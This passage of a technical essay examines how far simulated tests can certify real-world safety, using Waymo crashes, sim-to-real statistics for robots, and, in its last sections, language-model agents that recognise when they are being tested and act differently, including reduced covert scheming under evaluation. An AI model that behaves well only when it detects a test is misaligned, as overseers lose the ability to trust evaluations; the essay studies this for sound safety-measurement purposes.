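The second case caused no injuries. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck kept driving, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo (2024) explained that its software had mispredicted the pickup's movement because the two trucks kept pointing in different directions.

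Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes the chance of meeting such a combination as exceptionally low. It does not state whether the company's simulations had included a vehicle towed at an angle. The second collision shows a problem with treating encounters as independent. All cars in a fleet run the same software, and one unusual truck can meet several of them on the same evening, so failures can cluster even when the average rate is low.

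Two years later, a Waymo car was following the directions of a police officer controlling traffic when something briefly hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the car had stopped as instructed. When it could no longer see the officer, it moved forward and collided with another vehicle.

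In this crash and in Cruise's, the software lost track of a person it still needed to account for. A simulator that gives the policy the exact position of everyone nearby, as in the Autoware tests described earlier, cannot reproduce that kind of failure. A real event may therefore lie outside what the simulator can produce because of what the sensors miss, even when the road users move in ordinary ways.

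### Estimating the unseen from events seen once

A developer can estimate the total probability of the events missing from the recordings without being able to list them. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The developer sorts n recorded scenarios into kinds and counts the kinds that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing probability is this count divided by n.

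This works because a recording that is the only one of its kind would be new to a collection made up of all the others. The share of such recordings therefore estimates the probability that the next real scenario will be new. If 100,000 recorded encounters include 100 kinds that occur only once, the estimate is 100/100,000, or 0.1%. Combined with the simulated failure rate of one in a million, this gives the limit of about 0.001 calculated above.

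The estimate covers kinds of encounter missing from the recordings, but the simulator may not produce the same kinds that the recordings contain. It may combine familiar movements into new scenarios, or drop kinds it saw only once in training. For a certificate, it is safer to test the simulator's coverage directly. The developer first fixes a list of the kinds the simulator can produce, then records 100,000 further encounters and counts those not on the list. If 100 are not on the list, the 95% binomial upper limit on ε is 0.118%. If all are on the list, the limit is 0.003%. Like the distance measurements in the previous section, this limit cannot be expected to fall much below 1/n.

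Both methods depend on how finely the developer sorts the scenarios into kinds. If every small difference in speed or position creates a new kind, all 100,000 encounters are unique and the Good–Turing estimate is 100%. If the only kinds are "vehicle ahead" and "no vehicle ahead", the estimate is zero. A sensible rule is to put two scenarios in the same kind only if a test of one is also good evidence about the other. But a developer may not know whether it is until something goes wrong. Before the collisions in Phoenix, a developer would naturally have put all towed vehicles in one kind, and the recordings could easily have contained many of them.

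### Limiting where the system operates

Developers can also keep a system away from conditions they have not tested. Suppose 60% of the new scenarios in the example occur in heavy rain or near roadworks, and these conditions make up 5% of all encounters. If the car never drives in them, the probability of a new scenario falls from 0.1% to 0.0004/0.95, or about 0.042%. The certificate then applies only to the remaining 95% of encounters.

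Waymo has used such limits after several incidents. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove onto a flooded road. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the water swept it into a creek, and that a crew had pulled another Waymo car from high water in the city 16 days earlier. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) explains that the cars could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down but still fail to stop. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps on the day of the second incident. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur during intense rain.

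In November, California imposed a broader restriction, barring Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the US while it worked on a fix. According to AutoSpies, the company's filing lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury.

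A broad restriction like this one also prevents failures that nobody has thought of yet. A car that stays off freeways cannot fail in any freeway scenario, whereas training it on closed lanes may help only with closed lanes. But restricting where a car drives does little about events that can happen on any street, such as a pedestrian being thrown from the next lane.

They also need a way to recognise the boundary and a safe response when conditions change during a trip. The car that dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this term means only a stable stop, and the risk need not be minimal. A certificate for a restricted system should therefore cover the moments when the car crosses the boundary and whatever it does next.

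### Adding scenarios to the simulator

Generative models can widen the prior by adding scenarios that are rare or missing in recordings of ordinary driving. Some, called world models, generate whole scenes, often as video, and could add floodwater or an overturned lorry, while others generate only movements. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a model of normal driving with data from crashes between human drivers.

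The method starts with a network that predicts how road users normally move. A second network, trained only on crash data, learns a compact description of risky situations from seven numbers: the relative position, heading and speed of two vehicles, and the speed of each. To create a dangerous scenario, the program adjusts the first network until its predictions resemble a chosen type of risk. This makes good use of scarce crash data, because the first network already predicts how vehicles move and the crash data is needed only to learn what makes a situation dangerous.

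The simulator's traffic is then a mixture of normal and risky behaviour. In a mixture with known frequencies, the weight on risky behaviour would be the share of real traffic that behaves this way. Here the weight is always 0 or 1, and it switches to 1 when the program detects a risk factor. That works for generating targeted tests, which is what Lu and colleagues designed the system to do. But the resulting crash rate depends on how often the weight switches to 1, and that frequency does not measure how often people drive dangerously.

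Suppose a car fails in 20% of the added scenarios. These scenarios add 0.0002 to the real failure rate if they make up one in a thousand real encounters, but only 0.0000002 if they make up one in a million. The simulated results are identical in both cases, so the developer needs real data to tell how common the scenarios are.

The tests do allow a lower limit if such data exist. Let ε₁ be the real probability of scenarios that the wider simulator now covers, and ε₂ the probability of those it still lacks. If R_new is the failure rate in the added scenarios, then

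R(P_real) ≤ R_inside + ε₁ × R_new + ε₂

If the additions cover 90% of the missing scenarios in the example, the limit falls from about 0.001 to 0.000001 + 0.0009 × 0.2 + 0.0001, or about 0.00028. The lower limit requires evidence that the missing scenarios have a total probability of one in a thousand, that the generator covers 90% of that probability, and that it produces the added scenarios in realistic proportions.

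Widening the prior also makes the KL divergence finite, which can be misleading. If the developer gives the new scenarios a total weight of one in a million, and they make up one in a thousand real encounters, the divergence drops from infinity to about 0.006 nats. This looks like a close match, but the simulator still makes these scenarios a thousand times too rare. Widening the prior also can't add scenarios that the model has no way to represent. For example, none of the seven numbers used by Lu and colleagues can represent a closed lane, standing water or a police officer's hand signal.

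### Measuring how far scenarios have to move

Total variation and KL divergence treat any two different scenarios as equally different. If a simulator produced gaps between cars of exactly 10, 11 or 12 metres, and every real gap were 10 centimetres shorter, the total variation would be 1 and the KL divergence infinite. The Wasserstein distance takes account of how similar the scenarios are. It is the smallest average distance the simulated scenarios would have to move for their distribution to match the real one, which in this example is 10 centimetres.

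The distance limits the difference in average cost if similar scenarios have similar costs. Let L be the largest amount by which the cost can change per unit of distance. Mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant. Then

average real cost ≤ average simulated cost + L × W

where W is the Wasserstein distance. If the average repair bill rises by at most $200 for each metre by which the gap shrinks, the real average is at most $20 higher than the simulated one. The limit holds even though none of the real gaps ever occurred in the simulator.

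A collision indicator has no such constant, because a tiny change in the scenario can raise it from 0 to 1. For example, a car that stops 5 centimetres short of the vehicle ahead in every simulated run might hit it in every real run. The developer can replace the indicator with a smoother cost that equals 1 for a collision, 0 if the car stays at least half a metre away, and a value in between for near misses. This cost is never lower than the indicator, so an upper bound on its average also bounds the collision rate.

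The penalty can still be large. If a one-metre change in the scenario alters the clearance by at most one metre, a half-metre margin gives L = 2 per metre, and a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 metres adds 0.2 to the limit. A penalty of one in a million would require a distance of half a micrometre. A wider margin would reduce L but count more harmless runs as partial failures. The assumption about clearance may also be wrong, because a small change in the scenario can make a policy swerve instead of brake.

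Even with the Wasserstein distance, the penalty is still at least ε for events unlike anything in the simulator. If new scenarios with total probability ε lie at least a distance D from every simulated one, they add at least εD to the Wasserstein distance and LεD to the penalty. If the loss is 1 in a new scenario and 0 in the nearest simulated one, at distance D, then LD must be at least 1, so the penalty is at least ε. The penalty can be smaller only for new events close to simulated ones.

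How close an event is to familiar scenarios also depends on how distance is measured. The pickup in Phoenix took up about as much road as any other pickup, so a distance based on positions would have put it near those scenarios, even though the outcome was very different.

### A Wasserstein penalty in robot training

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use a Wasserstein bound to train robots that have to stay within a safety budget. They train each policy in many simulators with different physical properties, such as friction. The policy's real cost is at most its average simulated cost plus

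γ × L_C / (1 − γ) × average Wasserstein distance between simulated and real next states

L_C limits how fast the expected future cost changes with the robot's state, and γ is the discount factor. The proof assumes L_C exists for every policy. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the distance per step by 99 L_C.

Because the real distance is unknown, the method estimates it from disagreement among the simulators. At each step, several of them predict the next state, and the method adds a penalty proportional to the variance of their predictions. The policy learns to avoid situations where the simulators disagree.

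In real tests on a small race car and a four-legged robot, policies trained this way met their safety limits, while policies from ordinary training with varied simulators met them only in simulation. These results are reasonable evidence that the penalty helps, but each policy had only five real trials on the car or ten on the robot, far too few to certify a low failure rate.

The theorem that As and colleagues use to justify the variance estimate again requires the support condition. It assumes that the KL divergence from the real robot's behaviour to the average simulator is small, but the divergence in this direction is infinite if the real robot can do anything the simulators cannot.

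The theorem's correction for using a limited number of simulators also grows with the number of possible states. Eight simulators were enough in the experiments, but with eight simulators and 1,000 states, one term in the proof is about 16 times the largest distance between any two states. This makes the bound vacuous, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

Disagreement among the simulators is a useful warning when the real machine resembles at least some of them. But simulators that all leave out floodwater would agree about what happens on a flooded road, so the penalty there would be close to zero.

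## Can a few real trials replace the assumption about distance?

The certificates in the earlier sections depend on an assumed limit on the distance between simulated and real traffic, which data can rarely justify. A developer who can run the tested policy in the real world, even a few dozen times, can drop the assumption. Several recent methods combine such trials with simulation and stay valid however wrong the simulator is. They work well for fairly common outcomes but add almost nothing when a failure is too rare to occur in the real trials.

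A few real trials alone give wide confidence intervals for a policy's success rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, by Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), notes that most robotics studies test a policy only 20 to 40 times. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is at least 83.2%, and distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy.

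### Pairing each real trial with a simulated one

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a robot arm fails to pick up an object. In 100 real trials, it fails 30 times. The developer rebuilds each trial in a simulator, with the same object in the same place, and 20 of these simulated twins fail. The developer then simulates 10,000 further cases from the same distribution, and 22% fail. The estimate of the real failure rate is

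average simulated result in the further cases + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

= 22% + (30% − 20%) = 32%

The real trials alone give an estimated failure rate of 30%. But the simulator's failure rate is 20% on those 100 cases and 22% in general, which suggests that the 100 cases were slightly easier than average, so the estimate rises to 32%.

Statisticians developed this method, called prediction-powered inference, to combine a few careful measurements with many machine-learning predictions. Badithela and colleagues apply it to robots under the name SureSim.

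The estimate is right on average, and its interval is valid, even if the simulator is useless. The simulated failure rate is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels on average and leaves the real rate. If the simulator reported success every time, the estimate would be the real average of 30%. If it reported coin flips, the estimate would still be centred on the true rate, but the interval would be wider because the variance of each pair's difference would be 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46, compared with 0.21 for the real outcomes alone.

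The cancellation works only if the paired cases and the further cases come from the same distribution. For a certificate about deployment, that distribution has to be P_real. In driving, the further cases can come from recordings of human drivers. A developer who stages trials in a laboratory gets a guarantee for the laboratory's mix of objects, which may differ from the mix in a customer's kitchen.

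There are two ways to get a confidence interval. The older one computes an interval for the average difference and another for the simulated average, then adds them. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which proposes a way of evaluating robot manipulation, uses this method. SureSim's main version combines all the results into one list and computes a single interval, which is usually narrower. Both methods are valid for any number of trials, because they assume only that cases are drawn independently and scores lie within a fixed range.

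### How much a simulator saves

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a closely related method called control variates. It multiplies every simulated result by a factor β, so that a developer can rely less on a poor simulator. With n pairs, N further simulations and the best choice of β, the share of the variance that the simulator removes is

N / (N + n) × correlation²

where the correlation is between real and simulated results in the same case. If 18 of the robot arm's 100 cases fail in both worlds, the correlation is 0.65 and the simulator removes 42% of the variance. The 100 pairs are then as informative as 174 real trials would be without a simulator. The best β is 0.74, which changes the estimate to 31.5%. Without this factor, the pairs would be worth about 160 real trials.

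The table applies the formula to 100 pairs and 10,000 further simulations.

| Correlation | Variance removed | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 101 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 194 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 505 |

A constant error in the simulator doesn't lower the correlation, which would be 1 if every simulated score were exactly 0.3 too low. But even a perfect simulator can have a low correlation when outcomes depend on chance. In the merging example, the policy's choices are slightly random, so a sharp cut-in that ends in a collision on the road may end safely in simulation. With the real mix of traffic and correct collision rates, the correlation between single runs is only 0.35, and the simulator removes at most 12% of the variance. If the developer simulates each scenario many times and uses the average, the correlation rises to 0.59 and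 the maximum reduction in variance to 35%. Badithela and colleagues similarly simulate 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one and average the results.

A developer can't be sure of the correlation in advance. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs.

The control-variate intervals in *Sim2Val* are also less reliable than SureSim's, because they use a variance estimated from the same small sample. Badithela and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with a known average and 100 pairs. When the correlation was high, the control-variate intervals missed the true average more often than their stated confidence level allows as the number of simulations grew. SureSim's intervals maintained their stated confidence level throughout.

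### What paired tests have found

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made an early comparison of this kind for driving. They built a digital copy of part of a test track in California and simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system. In 2% of 1,294 simulated tests, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which they counted as unsafe. They chose seven of the simulated cases and ran them 23 times on the track, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

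| Simulated result | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe (5 cases) | 1 run | 14 runs |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. The correlation in this table is about 0.61, but results varied a lot between runs of the same case. In one case, the smallest distance was 4.8 metres in simulation and ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres on the track.

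The simulator was good at finding dangerous cases, but the cases it wrongly labelled safe could matter more for the overall failure rate, because 98% of the simulated tests were safe. If one in 15 of those were unsafe on the track, they would produce about five times as many unsafe runs as the cases it had flagged as dangerous. One in 15 is probably too high, since the single unsafe run came from a case that Fremont and colleagues had picked because it was close to the danger zone. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees for the real car.

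Luo and colleagues used a newer kind of simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, including the camera images. They compared it with real drives by the same policy, 138 at intersections and 75 on curvy roads, and added 781 and 423 further simulations, respectively. For both the nearest distance to another vehicle and the average deviation from the lane centre, simulated and real values had correlations above 0.9, and using the simulator cut the variance of the estimates by 70% to 83%. For the nearest distance at intersections, 138 real drives plus the simulations were as informative as 807 real drives alone. The simulated and real results probably agree partly because the simulator starts with the other vehicles where they really were. Both quantities describe ordinary driving, and the comparison includes no crash rates.

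The same method did little for a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues gave it 200 random velocity commands, measured how closely it followed each one for two seconds, and repeated the commands in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated errors was only 0.07, and using the simulator reduced the variance by 0.3%. They then trained a small model on 40 of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This increased the reduction to 6%, about the same as adding 13 real trials. They state that real testing alone would have needed 38% more trials, but this figure doesn't count the 40 pairs used to train the model.

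SureSim's experiments used a Franka Panda robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on the same task with other objects. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model fine-tuned on seven objects. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. Each analysis used 60 pairs and either 700 or 2,100 further simulations.

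| Policy | Correlation | Average real score | Average score of simulated twins | Average score in further simulations | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.17 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | none |

For the tomato policy, the 90% confidence interval for the average score shrank from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. More simulations would not narrow it much further, because 60 pairs leave the average difference between simulation and reality uncertain.

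The three easier positions show that simulations may not improve the estimate even when their average score is close to the real one. The simulated scores were only five points too low on average, but the real robot almost always succeeded, and the simulated scores did not predict its few failures. The differences between paired scores varied twice as much as the real scores did, so adding the simulations could only make the estimate worse.

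These experiments did not fully meet SureSim's condition. The additional simulations used objects from a different collection, because no large library exists that pairs real objects with 3D models. For π₀ with four positions, the simulated score was 0.82 on the real objects and 0.77 on the other collection. This difference pulls the estimate about 0.05 below the real average, an error the confidence interval doesn't account for.

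### Doing without pairs

Real scenes can be hard to rebuild in a simulator, so in *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) replace the simulated twin with a neural network that predicts the real result. In one experiment, a robot arm had to stack two blocks. They trained the network to predict success from a photograph of the starting position, using 5,000 simulated attempts by a separate policy, then fine-tuned it on real attempts. They made 100 real attempts and photographed another 200 starting positions without running the robot.

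The estimate is the average prediction for the 200 photographs, plus the average difference between actual and predicted results in the real attempts. To avoid bias in the correction, the method splits the real attempts into groups and predicts each group with a network that was not trained on it. The simulated attempts affect only the accuracy of the predictions, so they can come from a different policy or an inaccurate simulator without biasing the estimate.

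This could reduce the cost of software updates, because results from earlier versions can help train the network. In a driving experiment with a detailed simulation in place of real driving, Luo and colleagues used 1,000 results from each of five earlier policies and 200 from the current one, and the variance fell by 38.4%. When they used results from the United States to help evaluate a policy in Germany, the variance of its average prediction error fell by 15% to 20%. The method's confidence intervals are approximations that become accurate only with large samples.

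Some methods need no real trials of the new policy. Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell, in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, use old real data from another policy to learn how to reweight simulated data. In a test on a real robot arm, the mean squared error was about 2.6 times smaller than with the simulator alone. But their guarantee assumes that the old data cover the situations the new policy reaches, and that the models they train can represent the true weights. A developer would have to justify these assumptions instead of the one about distance.

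### Betting on real outcomes

In the method of Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, simulated results never enter the estimate. The developer tests every possible failure rate m by betting against it with imaginary money. The account for each m starts at 1, and each real trial changes it in three steps:

1. Before the trial, the method uses the simulators to choose a stake λ. A positive stake bets that failures are more common than m, and a negative one that they are rarer.
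2. The developer runs the real trial and records y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
3. The method multiplies the account by 1 + λ(y − m).

If an account ever reaches 20, the method rules out that failure rate. The certificate is the range of rates that remain.

If m is the true failure rate, y − m is zero on average. The account therefore does not grow on average, whatever the stakes, as long as the method fixes each stake before it sees the outcome. By Ville's inequality, an account that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So the method wrongly rules out the true rate at most 5% of the time, for any set of simulators.

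To choose the stakes, each simulator supplies a predicted average and variance for the outcome. The method combines them into weighted averages a and v, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted the earlier real outcomes well. The stake is

λ = κ(a − m) / (v + (a − m)²)

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how boldly to bet. The method also caps λ so that the account stays positive.

Suppose a robot completes 29 real trials without a failure, and the developer wants to know whether its failure rate could be 10%. With κ = 1 and a simulator that predicts a 2% failure rate, the formula gives the largest negative stake allowed, about −1.1. Each success multiplies the account by about 1.11, so the account passes 20 on the 29th trial, which rules out 10%. A single failure would have wiped out almost the whole account. If the simulator instead predicts 30%, the stake is 0.8, which is in the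 wrong direction. Each success then multiplies the account by 0.92, leaving 0.09 after 29 trials. The certificate is still valid, but it is wider than necessary because it includes 10%.

The guarantee holds for all the trials at once, so a developer can check the certificate after each one and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. Checking and stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary binomial limit.

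Chen and Weng had outlined the idea in a short note, *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026). The later paper adds experiments with artificial data and three robots:

- a humanoid robot followed joystick commands, and a motion-capture system measured its errors in speed and turning;
- a robot arm on a moving base searched for small targets, a stand-in for putting a peg in a hole, in 48 recorded runs from a US standards agency;
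- a four-legged robot stood still while a 500-gram steel ball swung into it, and the researchers measured how far it shifted and turned.

On average, the certificates were 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods, with a spread of 16 percentage points. The average reduction was 32.26% with 30 real trials or fewer and 10% with ten or fewer. These averages leave out t-tests and z-tests, which don't guarantee the stated confidence here, and SureSim, which Chen and Weng could apply only to the humanoid.

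This average depends on how loose the other methods' intervals are, and halving the width of a loose interval is less impressive than it sounds. After 30 trials without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the standard methods the paper discusses, would limit the failure rate to 25%, while an exact two-sided binomial interval would limit it to 12%.

The results also give little evidence about the value of realistic simulation. For the arm and the four-legged robot, the "simulators" were general-purpose probability distributions with no model of either machine. In effect, the method started with many guesses about the average and variance and used the real outcomes to find which ones fitted. For the humanoid, three versions of a physics simulation did about as well as much larger sets of such guesses, and narrowed the certificate faster in the early trials. Chen and Weng's theory gives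 a reason why large sets work. The set needs at least one simulator with nearly the right average and variance, and the penalty for adding others grows only with the logarithm of their number. With a deliberately biased set of seven, certificates were on average 22.9% narrower than those of rival methods, but the spread of 60 points suggests that some were wider.

### Failures that do not occur in the trials

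For fairly common failures, real trials can replace the distance assumption. If the car in the merging example drove through 300 randomly chosen real encounters and collided three times, the binomial upper limit on its failure rate would be about 2.6%. That is about the same as the 2.63% certificate from 10,000 simulated runs, and it needs no assumptions about the simulator. Pairing could lower the limit slightly.

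Suppose instead that the car fails once in a million encounters. It will almost certainly complete the 300 encounters without a collision, which gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate, 10,000 times the true rate. None of the methods above can improve much on this bound.

Even simulators that predict the real failure rate perfectly cannot bring a betting certificate's limit below the binomial limit of about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The largest permitted stake multiplies the account for m by at most 1/(1 − m) after each such trial, so after n of them the account is at most 1/(1 − m)^n. It can reach 20 only if (1 − m)^n is at most 0.05, which is the same condition that gives the binomial limit.

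Pairing each real trial with a simulated twin has the same problem. If all n pairs match, the simulator could still be wrong in up to about 3/n of cases, and all of those could be real failures that it misses. The developer would have to add this 3/n to the simulated failure rate, so the resulting limit is no better than the one from the real trials alone.

Approximate intervals can be dangerously narrow. If no real or simulated run fails, the estimated variance is zero, and the large-sample formulas in *Sim2Val* and *X4Val* give a failure rate of exactly zero with no margin of error. Luo and colleagues present *Sim2Val* as a method for averages and leave rare, severe outcomes to other kinds of testing.

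A simulator can still help choose which real tests to run, as it did for Fremont and colleagues. Badithela and colleagues also suggest concentrating real trials where the simulator is least accurate. Such trials find faults quickly, but they overstate the failure rate unless the developer weights each result by how common that case is on the road. For the hesitating pedestrian, the weight depends on how often people stop halfway across in front of a turning car, which neither the simulator nor the track can measure.

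## Does the argument hold for tests of language-model agents?

Most of the argument holds for language-model agents, because the total variation bound needs only a fixed policy, a definition of failure and two distributions of scenarios. A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its scenario consists of a prompt, a set of tools and the environment behind them, such as a company's code and the colleagues who answer the agent's messages. The policy is the model together with its settings and the software around it. Developers use past logs, or synthetic requests that resemble them, as the prior. The adversary is a red team, which consists of people or programs that search for situations where the agent misbehaves. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes automated auditors that modify a task, observe the agent's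 response and adapt their next attempt.

With these substitutions, the bound R(P_real) ≤ R(P_sim) + TV(P_real, P_sim) still holds, as do Pinsker's inequality, the two-step route through the prior and the binomial limit on sampling error. If users reply to what the agent wrote, the scenario has to include the rule that determines their replies, as it did for drivers who react to the tested car.

However, the distances tend to be larger for text and harder to measure. A red-teaming model writes a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and KL divergence adds up over the tokens. If the model diverges from ordinary users by only 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token prompt diverges by 5 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound once the divergence reaches 2 nats. Almost every long prompt in a log is also unique, so the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share would be close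 to 100% unless the developer sorts prompts into broad kinds. P_real can also move towards the policy's weaknesses after release, because one user who finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards can share it with thousands of others.

### When the tested model recognises the test

The language model being tested can serve as the classifier described earlier, whose balanced accuracy a implies a total variation of at least 2a − 1. If the model distinguishes tests from real use with a balanced accuracy of 90%, the total variation is at least 0.8. Then, even if the model never fails in 10,000 tests, the additive bound cannot guarantee a real failure rate below 80.03%.

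A cap on the likelihood ratio might still give a useful limit. Suppose the model labels 90% of tests and 90% of real cases correctly. The situations it labels as real make up 90% of real use but only 10% of tests, so the cap must be at least 9. If 9 were enough, the limit after 10,000 tests without a failure would be 0.27%. But these accuracy figures only rule out a cap below 9, and some situations could be far more than nine times as common in real use as in tests.

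The tested model can also act on the difference it detects. It would be an unlucky coincidence if a driving policy failed only in the scenarios that simulation underrepresents. A language model could fail in this way because it behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose the model above fails in 1% of the cases it takes to be real and never in the others. Its failure rate is then 0.1% in tests and 0.9% in deployment.

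More generally, let f_real be the failure rate when the model takes a situation to be real, and f_test the rate when it takes the situation to be a test. If nothing else about the situation affects failures, then

R(P_real) − R(P_sim) = (2a − 1) × (f_real − f_test)

The additive bound allows for the worst case, in which the second factor is 1. But if the cue doesn't affect the model's behaviour, this factor is zero and the failure rates are equal, however accurately the model recognises tests. A large distance between test and deployment can therefore produce little or no difference in behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated.

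### An experiment on the cue

To show invariance, a developer would have to change whether the model classifies a task as a test while keeping the task itself the same. They could take several thousand tasks, add signs of testing to a random half, remove such signs from the rest, and compare the failure rates. They would also have to check that the model classifies the tasks without those signs as real about as often as it does tasks in deployment. Otherwise the experiment compares two groups that the model classifies as tests equally often.

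If 3,000 tasks in the realistic group produced no failures, f_real would be at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. Under the formula above, the cue could then add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the real failure rate, instead of 80. This result would apply only to the kinds of task in the experiment, and would provide little information about failures much rarer than one in a thousand.

The evidence so far gives no reason to assume that a model's behaviour is invariant to whether it thinks it is being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which explicit reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions in tests for scheming, and removing that reasoning could increase them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that several studies found changes in safety-relevant behaviour when researchers used access to a model's internal workings to strengthen or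 suppress its representation of being tested.

Agents can also behave worse in a test than in real use. OpenAI researchers compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about what the test measured seem to matter. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% where they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions. These guesses weren't randomly assigned, so part of the difference may come from the tasks themselves, and the researchers say they matched tests to real cases only approximately. OpenAI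 says models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them.

The developer of a new model therefore cannot know in advance whether its tests overstate or understate the real failure rate. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026, partly addresses this question. As cheema describes it, reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that the report gives little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

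### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which were tests. The transcripts were split equally between tests and real use, and between chat and agent tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent tasks.

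Li and colleagues tested 12 models, including several newer ones, on 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They chose up to five questions per model from a list of 20, because a question that works well for one model can do little better than chance for another. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

These scores are not balanced accuracies. They are AUROC values, the probability that a randomly chosen test looks more like a test to the model than a randomly chosen real conversation does. To convert them, plot the share of tests that the model flags against the share of real conversations it flags, for every possible cut-off. AUROC is the area under this curve. The curve can never rise above the diagonal by more than the total variation, so the area is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. Rearranging gives

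TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC))

Ignoring sampling error, an AUROC of 0.76 therefore implies a total variation of at least 0.31, an AUROC of 0.89 at least 0.53, and an AUROC of 0.95 at least 0.68.

Asking "is this a test?" may prompt the model to consider a possibility it would otherwise have missed. This matters for predicting behaviour, since nobody asks an agent this question while it works, but the lower limit on the distance is still valid because any classifier gives one. A more serious problem is that other models wrote many of the real transcripts. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the writer explained 11% of the variation in how test-like real transcripts appeared. Part of the measured distance may therefore reflect differences in writing style between models rather than differences between scenarios. Their real transcripts also come from public sources, which may not match any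 company's traffic.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues avoided both problems by using OpenAI's own traffic and having one model, GPT-5.2, produce all the transcripts. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The total variation between each group and real use is therefore at least about 0.94. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because one group consists of competition mathematics problems, which ordinary users seldom ask about.

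The model rarely mentioned its suspicions while working. On tests for scheming, its reasoning mentioned that it was in an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of cases, although the copies recognised 99.99% of the transcripts as evaluations when asked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise warns that a model's silence about being tested is no evidence that it is unaware of the test.

### Why 96% is not an accuracy

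In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published a higher figure. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure covers only tests, and balanced accuracy also depends on how often the model considers the same possibility in real use.

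| Same suspicion in real use | Balanced accuracy | Total variation at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.5% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.46 |
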